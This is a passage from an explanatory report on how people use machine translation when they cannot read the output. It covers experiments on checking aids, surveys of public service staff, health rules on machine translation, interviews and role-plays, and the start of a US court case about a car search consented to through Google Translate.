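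People can do little with highlighted errors if they can't read the highlighted words. The highlights in the Spanish experiment appeared only on the Spanish text, and one participant complained that the aid "doesn't tell me what the highlighted translated words mean". Zouhar and colleagues avoided this problem by tracing each suspicious Czech or Estonian word back to the English word it came from and highlighting that instead. Their highlights still didn't improve quality, probably because they were often wrong. The underlying model scored between 0.14 and 0.37 at finding bad words, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed errors with false alarms.

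People also need to be able to read the material they compare a translation against. Han and colleagues gave a third group a written transcript of the French speech. People with intermediate French scored 56.7 with the transcript and 30.0 without it, but those with basic French scored 34.0 with it and 39.6 without. The groups were tiny, but the pattern makes sense, since a French transcript is of little use to someone who can barely read French.

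People may miss an omission even when they can read both texts. Mao and colleagues showed participants difficult philosophical prose next to a version that had lost much of its content, and the participants' ratings didn't reflect the loss. A doctor will easily follow the discharge instructions she wrote, but a charity worker checking a legal notice might not understand the original or the backtranslation well enough to notice a missing condition. A question-answer table could help by breaking the text into smaller pieces, but none of these experiments tested one on difficult prose.

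In *OUVIA*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026) gave senders a different kind of evidence: what a reader had understood. The senders were 174 English speakers who knew no Portuguese. Each read aloud requests of 40 to 60 words, such as a description of symptoms for a pharmacist, and one of four systems translated the recordings into Portuguese. A Portuguese speaker answered questions about each translation. Someone who knew both languages then marked the answers and scored the translation from 0 to 100.

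The senders rated their satisfaction, their trust and their willingness to use each translation from 1 to 5, first after seeing only the Portuguese text and then after seeing the marked answers and the score. Average ratings fell by about 0.2 points among white and Black Americans and by 0.4 among native Hindi speakers. The bilingual markers had given the Hindi speakers' translations the lowest scores, so the larger fall was at least partly justified. Ratings also became more spread out, which suggests that senders were distinguishing more between translations rather than lowering every rating equally.

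Senders' final ratings correlated more strongly with the share of questions the reader had answered correctly (rank correlation 0.63) than with the overall score (0.56). Senders had seen both, so they seem to have given more weight to concrete evidence of what the reader had understood than to a general verdict. The study did not separately measure whether relying on each translation was right, so these results don't prove that senders would make better decisions.

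A sender outside the experiment has no bilingual person to mark the reader's answers. She could ask the reader to explain the message in their own words, as doctors do with patients, but she would need machine translation to read the reply. A wrong answer might mean that the machine mistranslated the message, that the reader misunderstood it, or that the machine mistranslated the reply.

The case against verdicts also depends on how accurate the tested verdicts were. The explanations in the Spanish experiment came from a 2024 model much weaker than those available in late 2026. If a newer model could identify nearly every serious error, following its advice would be better than having a hurried person compare two texts. But the sender could not spot the remaining wrong verdicts, and a long record of good ones would give her less and less reason to look. None of the three experiments with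 senders who could not read the translation tested whether people decide better with a strong model's verdict, with a backtranslation or with both.

### Why the results for backtranslation differ

Backtranslation left quality unchanged in the Czech and Estonian experiment, barely changed the physicians' overall score and clearly improved decisions about the Spanish translations. The Czech and Estonian result is the easiest to reconcile with the others because Zouhar and colleagues measured whether people could use backtranslation to produce a better text. This is harder than recognising a bad one, since a sender who sees that something has gone wrong may not know which English words to change.

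The physicians and the people judging Spanish had much the same task, so their results probably differed mostly because the translations contained different kinds of errors. Nine of the ten bad Spanish translations were human translations with a serious planted error, such as an altered or missing detail. Errors of that kind usually stay visible in a backtranslation.

In the physicians' experiment, Google Translate made the errors and also produced the backtranslations. Mehandru and colleagues had chosen sentences partly because they contained words with several meanings, and backtranslation hides errors in such words most easily. That may be why only 31% of the backtranslation group were right about the sentence on ibuprofen and aspirin. People who use one app in both directions are in the same position as the physicians, so the Spanish results probably overstate how well backtranslation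 would work for them.

The language also matters. A person with no Spanish can still recognise numbers and words such as *hospital*, and participants judging alone were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The physicians could learn almost nothing from Chinese characters. Chinese sentences are also structured less like English, which may have made the back-translations more awkward and led physicians to reject good translations.

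The choice of measure explains little of the difference in results. Ki and colleagues also calculated confidence-weighted accuracy, and backtranslation raised it from 0.19 to 0.39, or from 19 to 39 on the physicians' scale. The stakes may explain more, because a doctor has good reason to withhold a drug instruction if its backtranslation sounds slightly odd, while someone with general advice for a neighbour might reasonably pass it on anyway.

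Researchers have not yet settled this question for current systems. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on finding discrepancies in translated manuals for farm machinery, still draws on these three experiments when it reviews backtranslation as an aid for users. It notes that none of them used a backtranslator trained on the documents it checks. One trained on a hospital's own leaflets might return medical terms more reliably, but it could also learn to turn a familiar mistranslation back into the expected English.

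### Liking an aid and deciding well with it

People were poor judges of which aids helped them. In the Spanish experiment, participants rated the helpfulness of their aid from 1 to 5, and explanations, backtranslations and question-answer tables all averaged 4.39. But explanations improved accuracy only about half as much as either of the other aids. One participant liked the explanations because they "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." Someone who can't check those answers could easily find wrong ones just as helpful.

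Participants recognised that highlights were the weakest aid, rating them 3.83 for helpfulness and finding them the most tiring to use. Highlights on words the reader cannot understand are frustrating, whereas a fluent explanation can be wrong without causing any frustration.

The physicians' opinions matched their results on dangerous sentences even less. The QE group rated their confidence in using their system in clinical work at 2.6 out of 5. The backtranslation group rated theirs at only 1.6, although they had caught far more of the dangerous errors. They may have lost faith in Google Translate after reading the backtranslations, which would have been sensible, since nearly half the translations in the set were wrong.

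When asked what they would like instead, the physicians most wanted a simple indication of whether the translation was correct, an explanation of where the errors were, and categories of error that matter in medicine. The first is a verdict with less detail than the label that had misled nearly half of the QE group on the antibiotics. The other two would at least let a doctor see what had gone wrong, if the system found the error.

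The speed of a system can affect confidence. Zouhar and colleagues included a fast, simplified copy of their best Czech system. Native speakers rated its translations lower than the original system's (4.19 against 4.33), but participants were as confident in them (3.73 against 3.70). Participants requested about twice as many translations per message from the fast version, and the researchers suggest that its quick responses may have made up for its lower quality.

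A hospital that chooses an aid by asking staff which one they like could therefore end up with one that reassures them without improving their decisions. It would learn more by giving staff a set of translated sentences that bilingual colleagues have already judged, most of them good and a few dangerously wrong. It could then count how many good and how many dangerous translations staff hand over with and without the aid.

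## Surveys of public service staff and the rules they work under

A hospital can choose an aid for its staff only if it knows they use MT. Much of this use is informal, on free apps and personal phones, so researchers have had to learn about it by asking people.

*Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts* (Vieira, 2024) reports a survey of people who work in health, social care, legal services, emergency services and the police. They were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each received £1 for a short screening questionnaire, and those who had used MT at work could earn another £2 for a longer one. The first questionnaire produced 2,520 valid responses and the second 829, so at least 33% of the sample had used MT at work.

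The true share may be closer to 40%, because 998 people said during screening that they had used machine translation for work. Some of them never completed the second questionnaire, and Vieira excluded 76 whose answers suggested they might have misunderstood, for example by confusing MT with an app that connects callers to human interpreters. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for the whole public sector, because Prolific's members are probably more comfortable online than most people and over 80% of the sample worked in health or social care.

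Of the 829 users, nearly half had used MT a few times in the past year, and 18% used it at least weekly. Almost all (96%) had used Google Translate. The most common purpose was to talk to someone in the same room (56%), followed by reading something without replying (45%). A nurse who relies on an app to talk to a patient can't check the translation of her own words or of the patient's answers.

Few of these users could have checked the output. They most often needed to translate from English to Polish, but 93% were native English speakers, and the foreign languages they knew best were French and Spanish. Of these users, 72% had never heard MT mentioned in workplace training, and another 8% said they had never had any training.

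They were nevertheless happy with MT. About 82% agreed that it had allowed them to achieve their objective, and only 11% thought it involved more risks than benefits. While 89% were at least somewhat confident that they could overcome language barriers with it, this includes the 37% who chose the middle of the five-point scale, so only about half were clearly confident.

The question also asked about people's ability to get past a language barrier, which is different from the accuracy of the translation. A paramedic who also has gestures, pictures and a bilingual neighbour to use can be confident of coping while doubting much of the app's output. Orrego-Carmona, Ghosh and Valdez, in *Reaching multilingual communities*, found limited confidence in translation quality among 45 staff of charities, councils and community groups in the English West Midlands. Most of their respondents were managers,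 so the contrast may also reflect who answered.

### The riskiest uses

Vieira also asked people to describe in their own words what they had used MT for, and draws on their answers in the book *Translate* (2026). Many of the tasks were minor, such as telling a patient when lunch was. But pharmacy staff had also used MT to take drug histories and advise patients on their medicines, and a doctor had used it to write medication instructions. A trainee psychologist who knew English and some French sent patients machine-translated letters, and often needed MT for Vietnamese and Polish.

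Twenty-one users brought up consent without being asked. Some had used MT to explain a procedure aloud, and others to translate written consent forms. Someone giving a blood sample can see the needle and pull their arm away, but they can't see what the laboratory will test for. A patient reading a consent form for surgery may have only the translation to go on.

Some staff used MT for the most difficult words. The Chartered Institute of Linguists' *AI Translation in UK Public Services* (2025) calls this a vicious circle, because complex terms need the most accuracy and are most often mistranslated. In late 2024, Vieira tested the phrase "to section you", which in Britain means to detain someone in hospital under the Mental Health Act. Google Translate's Portuguese version meant "to dry you". GPT-4 conveyed the general meaning in Portuguese, but a professional translator judged its Swahili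 version incorrect.

These answers show that risky uses happen, but not how often, because people described whatever came to mind. No respondent reported that MT had directly caused a death or a comparable disaster. That is only mildly reassuring, since a doctor who sends a patient home with Polish instructions that give the wrong dose may never learn what happened.

### A Finnish survey with a different kind of user

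For *Automatic translation in public services*, İlkılıç, Koponen and Nurminen surveyed public employees in Finland in autumn 2025, using an adapted version of the British questionnaire. Of the 449 valid responses, 368 came from people who had used MT at work. The last six rows of the table cover only these respondents.

| | UK, early 2024 | Finland, autumn 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worked in health or social care | 81% | 4% |
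| Had used MT at work | 33% | 82% |
| Used it at least weekly | 18% | 51% |
| Had used a chatbot to translate | 10% | 52% |
| Training had mentioned MT | 11% | 42% |
| Achieved their objective with MT | 82% | 88% |
| At least somewhat confident | 89% | 95% |
| Very confident | 12% | 24% |

The two surveys do not show that Finnish officials use MT more than twice as often as British ones. İlkılıç and colleagues recruited through a conference leaflet, personal contacts and emails that asked people to pass the invitation on. People who use MT are probably more likely to answer such an invitation, whereas Vieira screened a pool of workers whether or not they had used it. The largest group in Finland worked for regulatory authorities, a category that included many police officers. They mostly used MT to write messages or read documents, and only a quarter used it face to face. The 18 months between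 the surveys also gave people time to take up chatbots.

The most important difference is that many of the Finns could read both languages. Their most common pairs were Finnish with English and Finnish with Swedish, and 98% of all respondents spoke English. 77% said they relied on their own knowledge of the language alongside MT, compared with 25% in the UK. Their greater confidence may therefore have been more justified.

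But the Finnish sample also included people who used MT for Russian, Ukrainian or Arabic, usually without knowing the language. The published results don't report their confidence separately from that of colleagues who used it to polish English emails. İlkılıç and colleagues are preparing another survey that will ask people who can't read one of the languages how they judge the output.

### Why satisfied users may be wrong

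Users who seldom find out about errors can be content with a poor tool. Suppose that a share e of a person's translations contain a serious error and that the person finds out about a share d of those errors. After n translations, the chance that they have never discovered one is

(1 − e × d)ⁿ

if errors and discoveries are independent. Take some invented rates. If 10% of translations are wrong and the user discovers 5% of the errors, someone who has used MT 20 times has about a 90% chance of never having discovered an error (0.995²⁰), although about two of the 20 translations were wrong. If only 1% are wrong but the user discovers half of the errors, the chance is exactly the same. Users in these two situations would have equally good reason to feel satisfied, even though one of them has a tool that is wrong ten times as often.

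Nearly half of the British users had used MT only a few times in a year, too few to reveal even a high error rate unless the errors are obvious. Vieira's book describes a 2023 case in which the Chinese version of a New York City planning website gave the Chinese Communist Party a role in local planning decisions. Google had mistranslated CPC, the abbreviation for the City Planning Commission. A representative of the planning department said that nobody there had seen such a problem before, but people who can't read Chinese could easily have missed earlier ones.

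Satisfaction with a machine translation is better evidence of its quality for some tasks than for others. If a radiographer asks a patient to lie on her left side and she does, the translation was probably good enough. Someone who posts a translated letter gets no such feedback. Even in conversation, the feedback can be misleading. Orrego-Carmona and colleagues describe Swiss simulations of conversations between refugees and frontline workers in which participants reported no major difficulties, but interpreters who were watching noticed omissions and wrong pronouns.

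Surveys like these are good evidence that staff use machine translation, and of what they use it for and believe about it. They can't show whether those beliefs are justified, because nobody compared the translations with the originals. Staff who report high satisfaction may trust the tool too much, or they may be fairly judging a tool that usually works for simple exchanges.

### What the health rules require

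The National Health Service (NHS) in England has advised against MT for years. Its guidance for those who commission interpreting in primary care, such as family doctors' surgeries, says that services like Google Translate "should be avoided" because there is no assurance of their quality. The advice is not law, and few hospitals seem to follow it as a policy. According to do Carmo and Herbert (2025), half of the NHS trusts they asked (the bodies that run hospitals and other services) said they had no formal policy on MT, 15% said they had one, and only one trust mentioned the guidance.

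The advice still stands, but NHS England's *Improvement framework*, published in May 2025 as a supplement to the older document, complicates it. The framework acknowledges that staff across the NHS already use translation apps widely, and tells trusts to allow AI interpreting tools only under a clear policy and a risk assessment. NHS England also promised a national briefing on which tools are suitable and when, but does not appear to have published it by December 2026.

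The framework includes an example of MT used well. Family doctors in Frimley, in southern England, sent appointment reminders in six languages after bilingual staff had checked the AI translations. The practices reported fewer missed appointments, but the framework includes no figures and no comparison with practices that kept sending reminders in English.

In the United States, the requirement is legally binding. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, forbids discrimination in health care. Under a 2024 rule, organisations must take reasonable steps to give patients with limited English meaningful access to their services, and the National Health Law Program (2024), an advocacy group, says this covers virtually the whole health system. LanguageLine's *Section 1557 New Rule Unveiled to Enhance Nondiscrimination in Health Care* sets out when a qualified human translator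 must review a machine translation:

- when the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access
- when accuracy is essential
- when the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language

Any one of these is enough, so the rule must cover nearly every discharge sheet. A doctor may start with Google Translate but may not hand over the result unchecked. Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements* reports that the rule treats MT as a tool for text. The review requirement therefore doesn't fit the spoken conversations for which British staff mostly used MT.

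This requirement is still in force. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that dealt with gender identity, but a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has since weakened a related protection. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) reports that in July the department stopped treating unintended discriminatory effects as violations under its regulations for an older civil rights law. That change doesn't remove the review requirement, though it may be a sign that the department will enforce it less actively.

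HHS justified human review partly on the grounds that every study it had examined found error rates too high for use in health settings, as quoted in Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. The Seattle audit supports that conclusion for Somali but much less for Spanish, and the rule does not distinguish between the two languages.

### Whether a ban protects patients

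The case for a ban is that staff can't tell which translations are dangerous. Unaided participants in the Spanish experiment shared about half of the bad translations, so relying on nurses' judgement would let many errors through. A ban also gives a hospital a reason to pay for interpreters, which it might otherwise put off while staff seem to be managing with a free app.

Whether a ban on machine translation benefits patients depends on what they get instead. The Seattle figures for Spanish can be roughly compared by giving a sound discharge sheet 1 point, a faulty one −1 and no sheet 0. Of the 34 machine-translated sheets, 26 were sound and 8 faulty, for a total of 18 points. Of the professional ones, 30 were sound and 4 faulty, for a total of 26. On average, a patient therefore gains 8/34 of a point by getting a professional translation instead of a machine one, and loses 18/34 by getting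 nothing. A ban would help overall only if more than 2.25 patients got a professional translation for every one left with nothing.

If a faulty sheet did three times as much harm as a sound one did good, the machine's Spanish sheets would be worth 2 points in total and the professionals' 18. The ban would then be worthwhile if more than one patient got a professional translation for every eight who got nothing. In Somali, the machine's sheets were worth 1 − 33 = −32 points even if a faulty sheet did only as much harm as a sound one did good, so patients would be better off with no sheet at all. These weights are invented and probably overstate the harm from faulty sheets, but the calculation shows why one rule for all languages and texts is likely to be too strict for some patients and too lax for others.

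In England, the alternative to machine translation is often no translation at all. NHS England cites an estimate that the health service spends about £75.5 million a year on translation and interpreting, when meeting the need would cost £250 million to £300 million. It also describes a Romanian-speaking family whose child needed a scan under general anaesthetic. The hospital knew that they needed translations but sent the appointment letters only in English. The family worked out the time and place but not that the child had to fast beforehand, and staff cancelled the scan twice. The child later died of cancer, although nothing suggests that an earlier scan would have prevented this. The family would probably have learned about the fasting from even a mediocre machine translation.

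Bans may also lead staff to hide their use of MT. More than half of the British users had used it on their own devices, and some told Vieira they knew they weren't supposed to. One dementia support worker used it to calm very distressed patients who would otherwise have needed physical restraint and sedation. Hidden use is riskier than open use because nobody vets the tool, the patient's record may not mention it, and colleagues who later find a mistake cannot trace it.

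The surveys can't show how much bans contribute to this secrecy, because they didn't compare workplaces with and without bans. Some staff do obey bans. Of the 81 Finnish respondents who hadn't used MT, five said their employer forbade it. Some of Vieira's non-users gave NHS policy as their reason, but outright refusals were rare, and most said they would use MT if they had to. The Chartered Institute of Linguists, whose members include professional translators with something to lose from MT, considers a total ban impractical and undesirable.

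Human review is most practical for standard documents, yet in mid-2025 a nationally approved chemotherapy consent form existed only in English and Welsh. By contrast, requiring an interpreter before a nurse can ask whether a patient is thirsty would protect almost nobody. Instructions written for one patient at short notice are the hardest case. For these, the American rule makes sense if a reviewer can respond before the patient leaves, but hospitals that can't arrange this will be tempted to give patients the instructions in English.

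Giving a patient only an English letter may also break the rules, since American hospitals must provide meaningful access and NHS bodies have a legal duty to communicate accessibly. But a nurse is probably more likely to be blamed for using Google Translate against policy, which is her own decision, than for handing over the standard English letter, which is the usual procedure. Staff who worry about blame therefore have a reason to choose the English letter even when the translation would be better for the patient.

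## Interviews and role-plays on how people cope

When people use machine translation face to face, as most of the British staff did, the other person may frown, laugh or answer a different question from the one asked, any of which can reveal that a translation has failed. Researchers have relied on interviews, observation and role-play to study how people use this evidence.

### When staff use an app and when they wait

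Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi (2022) interviewed 20 American clinicians, mostly in family medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, for *Reliable and Safe Use of Machine Translation in Medical Settings*. Deng and colleagues seem to have drawn on these interviews, since the family doctor on hold at six in the morning appears in both papers.

Nineteen of the 20 had used Google Translate to check words in a language they partly knew. Only a few described using it to talk to a patient whose language they didn't know. They did so mainly when they couldn't get an interpreter and the questions were simple, such as whether the patient was in pain or felt sick. They considered an interpreter essential for consent to surgery.

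A symptom missed while taking a patient's history can do as much harm as a misunderstood consent form, though history-taking is sometimes treated as low-stakes because it carries less legal liability. *Older Migrant Patients and Health Care Professionals’ Experiences With Digital Translation Tools* (Rosendahl and Larsson, 2024) reviews nine studies, including a case report from Northern Ireland on the dangers of using Google Translate to take a history. The patient was a 60-year-old Bulgarian man whose vague abdominal pain turned out to be lymphoma.

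Vieira followed up the British survey by interviewing 18 social workers, 15 of whom had used MT at work. One had gone with the police to arrest a parent for hitting a child, and urgently needed to know who could look after the child. During the 30 to 40 minutes it took to arrange a telephone interpreter, the social worker used Google Translate to explain what was happening, which helped to calm the parent. This was probably a sensible use of MT, because the alternative was to say nothing and the interpreter could soon correct any mistakes.

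Some social workers also used MT to check interpreters, whom many of them distrusted. One feared that interpreters would soften the language of sexual abuse, and used Google Translate to make sure parents understood how serious the restrictions on them were. But if the app's translation differs from the interpreter's, a social worker who doesn't know the language can't tell which is wrong.

### Migrants who bring their own translator

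Migrants often have to supply the translation themselves. In *Unmet Needs and Opportunities for Mobile Translation AI*, Liebling, Lahav and colleagues (2020) compared the needs of migrant workers in India and immigrants in the United States with those of American travellers. According to Cronin and colleagues, the migrants found long conversations through a device stressful, and patients often had to operate it themselves in medical settings. In *Understanding and Being Understood*, Robertson and Díaz (2022) retell the story of one woman in the study who lost a job in the United States because her employer found communicating with her through an app too difficult.

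For *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services*, Ficerai-Garland, Groves and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 parents and other caregivers who used interpreters or translations at their children's medical visits. An Uzbek speaker double- and triple-checked Google Translate. A Mandarin speaker said, "I cannot tell whether it's accurate or not." A Spanish speaker photographed medicine instructions and used the translation to work out how much to give their daughter and how often.

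These caregivers all had trouble reading the other language, to varying degrees, and several clearly doubted MT. Some relied on it anyway because they had nothing else. A Pashto speaker whose daughter had severe toothache put everything into Google Translate because no interpreter was available. These interviews are better evidence than the museum experiment that people sometimes rely on MT because they have no alternative, but 20 interviews are too few to show how often this happens.

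### What a listener's reaction gives away

For *Using Voice-to-Voice Machine Translation to Overcome Language Barriers in Clinical Communication*, Hudelson and Chappuis (2024) had 14 health professionals in Geneva use a translation app or device in 60 real consultations. Hudelson sat in on 15 of them. The speaker, whether patient or professional, often watched the listener while the phone produced the translation. If the translation made no sense, the listener frowned or laughed, and one of the two usually rephrased the message or asked what it meant.

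Some of the errors came from the way people talk. When a speaker marked a question only by tone of voice, as in "You don't have hypertension?", the app could turn it into a statement. It also turned "one, two, three" into 123. Exchanges went most smoothly when the professional spoke in short turns and wrote down numbers and the names of medicines.

These reactions mostly expose errors that sound wrong. A patient who is clearly told to take two tablets has no reason to frown, even if the doctor said one. Hudelson and Chappuis did not systematically check the translations, and they acknowledge that important misunderstandings may have gone unnoticed.

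The professionals' own ratings of 52 consultations with Microsoft Translator varied greatly by language:

| | European languages (34 consultations) | Other languages (18 consultations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professional understood the patient | 88% | 39% |
| Professional thought the patient understood | 88% | 56% |
| Professional achieved their goals | 94% | 61% |
| Professional was satisfied with communication | 71% | 22% |

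In the non-European languages, professionals more often thought that patients understood them than that they understood the patients. They may have been right, because the team had advised them to use plain, complete sentences, while the app handled some patients' dialects badly. But people also notice their own confusion more easily than someone else's, especially if the other person nods politely.

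The results probably overstate how well the app works. The professionals volunteered, chose which consultations to include, and were told to avoid discussions that were emotional or involved consent. They also often failed to ask patients for their views, perhaps more often when a conversation had gone badly.

### A sensible reply can hide a misunderstanding

Robertson and Díaz could check what people had missed because they kept the original messages. They asked 19 pairs of people to role-play text conversations between a landlord and a tenant, a client and a cleaner, or a parent and a nanny. One person wrote in English and the other in Spanish, Farsi, Tagalog or Igbo, a Nigerian language. Each saw only their own messages and Google's translations of the other person's. Afterwards, the researchers showed participants both versions of the messages and asked whether they had understood.

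In one conversation, a parent wrote that a child had a cashew allergy and asked whether the nanny had experience with allergies and training with an EpiPen, an emergency adrenaline injector. The Igbo speaker playing the nanny understood from the translation that the child was stubborn, and replied, "I can handle them." The parent took this to mean that the nanny could manage a severe allergy. At the start of the interview afterwards, the nanny said, "I understood everything."

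The reply was reassuring because it fitted the question. If the translation had turned the allergy into something absurd, the nanny would probably have asked about it. Instead, the conversation made sense to both people, although they understood it differently.

People often carried on even when they noticed a problem. Robertson and Díaz recorded people ignoring the confusing part of a message 60 times, guessing its meaning 21 times, and asking for clarification 20 times. One Tagalog speaker received a baffling message about roofs that couldn't be used on Sundays, and replied only by asking when they could start. A sender may easily take such a reply to mean that the message was understood.

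Ignoring part of a message can be reasonable if the rest is enough to arrange a visit. People may also have done this more in the role-plays than they would in real life, because the danger to the child and the leaking ceiling weren't real. But real conversations have other pressures, such as a queue of patients or a fear of looking foolish.

The participants also differed from most people who depend on MT. At least one person in each pair knew both languages and could sometimes work out what a strange literal translation meant. All ten participants in the Farsi conversations worked for a technology company. The translations date from 2021, so current systems might well translate the allergy correctly. Better systems would probably make misunderstandings rarer, but the remaining ones could be just as hard to notice.

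### Who gets the blame

When a message seems rude or odd, the reader must decide whether to blame the translation or the person who wrote it. In one role-play, an Igbo speaker playing a tenant politely asked when the landlord could get someone to fix the ceiling. The English translation began "Please hurry up", and the participant playing the landlord thought the tenant was being surprisingly pushy. That participant had correctly blamed the machine earlier, when it left some words in Igbo. The pushy message was in good English, so there was no obvious sign of a mistranslation.

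People can also blame themselves when a translation is unclear or unsatisfactory. An English speaker who received *Sige po*, Tagalog for "okay", in an otherwise fluent message thought it might be slang that he was too old or too young to know. In Geneva, dissatisfied health professionals often blamed their own or their patients' lack of practice with the app. That was probably part of the problem, but practice won't help much if the app can't recognise a patient's dialect.

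Efforts to fix a translation can create new offence. One participant playing a client would normally have asked a polite question, but he kept simplifying it until it became "I want this building cleaned by tomorrow." The cleaner would have been wrong to conclude from this blunt message that the client was a blunt person. In another conversation, the translation of a simple clarifying question was so bad that the recipient thought the other person was tired of talking to them.

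Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi found that clinicians had trouble telling whether a patient had received a bad translation or didn't know the medical terms in their own language. A clinician who wrongly assumes the patient doesn't know the terms may repeat the explanation more slowly through the same faulty translation. Using different words is a better first response because it could help in either case.

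Reminding people that they are using machine translation may make them more forgiving. Robertson and Díaz cite a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which people blamed their partner less for errors if they believed a machine was translating than if they believed the partner was writing in a second language.

But people can also use machine translation as an excuse. One social worker told Vieira that judges always ask how she explained a decision to the family. If she said she had used Google Translate, the family could easily say they hadn't understood. They might be telling the truth, but without a record of the messages nobody could check. So it can make sense to refuse to use MT for a formal assessment, even if you think the translation is probably right.

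### Asking the listener to say it back

An orthopaedic surgeon told Mehandru and colleagues about ending every interaction with teach-back, which means asking patients to explain instructions in their own words. Some clinicians also asked interpreters to repeat what they had told the patient. Mehandru and colleagues call this back-translation, though it involves a human interpreter rather than a machine.

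When a doctor uses teach-back through an app, the message goes through three steps. The app translates the doctor's words, the patient interprets them and puts them in their own words, and the app translates the reply. Machine backtranslation leaves out the patient, so the two checks should catch different problems:

| What happened | Backtranslation | Patient's own words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Don't stay at home if you develop a fever" became "Do stay at home" | Shows the error | Show the error |
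| "Discharge" became *descarga*, an electric shock | Probably hides it | Show it, unless the patient repeats *descarga* |
| The app left out a sentence | Shows the gap | May hide it, since people leave things out when they summarise |
| The translation was right, but the patient misunderstood | Looks fine | Show the misunderstanding |
| The translation was clumsy, but the patient understood | May cause a false alarm | Look fine |
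| The patient understood, but the app mistranslated the reply | Not affected | Cause a false alarm |

The Chartered Institute of Linguists reported the fever example, which is a real mistranslation of cancer information. The rest of the table is reasoning, since none of these studies measured how many errors teach-back catches when used through MT. Most of the clinicians' examples involved an interpreter or no translation.

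The check works only if the patient uses their own words. If they read the translation aloud, the doctor gets little more than a backtranslation. Closed questions are also weak checks. Clinicians described patients who said "yes, yes, yes" to the doctor and then told a nurse they were unsure. In the role-play, the parent would have learned more by asking the nanny what was wrong with the child and what to do in an emergency.

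A doctor who gets a strange reply through a translation app can't tell from the reply alone where the problem arose. In an example with invented rates, the doctor sends 1,000 messages. The app mistranslates 50 of them, and the patient misunderstands 10% of the other 950, or 95. The patient understands the remaining 855, but the app mistranslates 10% of the replies to these, or about 86. If every one of these problems produces a strange reply, the doctor sees 231 strange replies. The patient has the wrong idea in 145 of these cases (63%) and has understood the message in the other 86 (37%).

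If the app mistranslated 30% of the replies instead, about 64% of the strange replies would be false alarms. This could easily happen, because the reply is often the harder part to translate. In Geneva, the app performed worst on patients' speech in non-European languages. In the role-plays, people reading English were confused more often than their partners writing in Igbo, Farsi or Spanish, although the opposite was true for Tagalog. Teach-back may therefore cause the most false alarms in the languages where doctors most need a check.

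One way around this is to ask for a reply that doesn't need translating. A family doctor who couldn't find a Marshallese interpreter mimed and drew the instructions, then had patients mime or draw what they had understood. A doctor using a translation app could ask a patient to count out the tablets for one day or point to the date of the next appointment. This works for actions but not for explaining why a treatment matters. *Usability of technological tools to overcome language barriers in healthcare*, a review, notes that informal methods such as gestures can lead to errors or leave out critical information.

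The request to repeat the message may itself need translating. Robertson and Díaz suggest giving users standard clarifying phrases that professionals have translated in advance. "Please tell me in your own words what you will do" would be a good candidate, because staff could use it in almost any conversation.

### Messages that nobody sends

Some staff respond to a language barrier by saying less. Clinicians told Mehandru and colleagues that they rescheduled appointments when they couldn't get an interpreter, or asked fewer questions. An obstetrician said that patients who needed an interpreter got 20 minutes when they should have had 40. Rosendahl and Larsson cite earlier studies in which health professionals communicated less with patients who spoke the local language poorly.

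This is underreliance only if MT would have been better than waiting or saying nothing. It is usually right to wait for an interpreter before surgery, but usually wrong to leave a patient guessing when the doctor will return because "I'll be back at three" might be mistranslated. The interviews can't show how often avoiding MT was the right choice, because nobody knows how an unsent message would have been translated.

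One doctor described a Russian-speaking patient who had learned during pregnancy that she had HIV. The patient refused an interpreter because she didn't want anyone else to know. During the birth, the doctor couldn't explain that she was getting antiretroviral drugs or that staff would take the baby away for treatment and blood tests. A translation app might have let them discuss this privately. In Geneva, 23 of the 30 patients who answered said that for intimate subjects, an app was as good as an interpreter or better. The doctor didn't mention whether anyone considered MT, so it isn't clear that distrust of it kept them from talking.

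There is little direct evidence that people abandon MT after one visible error, although doing so would fit Martindale and Carpuat's finding that clumsy translations damage trust. The closest case is a social worker who had never used MT but had recently tried a speech recognition tool that couldn't pick up what she said. She told Vieira that if she had to depend on such a tool for an assessment, she would probably insist on an interpreter.

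One bad experience is weak evidence about a tool's reliability. If an app fails in 10% of conversations, one new user in ten will see it fail the first time. Users who then give up will lose an app that would have worked nine times out of ten. Repeated failure is a better reason to stop. Hudelson and Chappuis dropped a handheld translator called Pocketalk after all four consultations with it went badly. If it worked half the time, the chance of four failures in a row would be about 6% (0.5⁴).

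The average failure rate may also be wrong for a particular person. Another social worker said that Google sometimes failed to recognize her pronunciation. If an app regularly has trouble with someone's accent, a failure on the first try predicts their future results better than a good average score.

Most of what researchers know about these choices comes from staff. Cronin and colleagues found only five studies of AI in live conversations between health professionals and migrants. Across them, 51 participants gave a clinical perspective and 35 gave a migrant's. The people who get the worst translations may be the least likely to complain. In the role-plays, Igbo and Farsi speakers were especially tolerant of errors because they were used to bad translations in their own languages.

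## Court records on searches, evidence and arrests

A misunderstanding between a nurse and a patient usually leaves no record, but an arrest that follows a machine translation can leave a detailed one. The Finnish survey showed that police officers use machine translation too. When an officer relies on an app and then makes an arrest, lawyers may argue for months over a single translated question. Interpreters testify about what the words meant, and a judge decides whether the officer should have relied on the translation.

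### "Can I search the car?"

On 21 September 2017, a Kansas state trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora because his car had a suspended registration. Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English and the trooper spoke no Spanish, so the trooper typed questions into Google Translate on his patrol car's laptop. Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish translations on the screen and answered, mostly in Spanish.

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas in *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the trooper learned that the driver was on his way to see an uncle and had $7,700 in cash in the car. The trooper then used Google Translate to ask whether he could search the car, pointing to his own eyes and then to the car. The driver agreed, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

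American police can search a car without a warrant if the driver consents, but prosecutors must prove that the consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given". In this case, the driver's lawyers argued that he had not understood the question and asked the judge to exclude the drugs as evidence.

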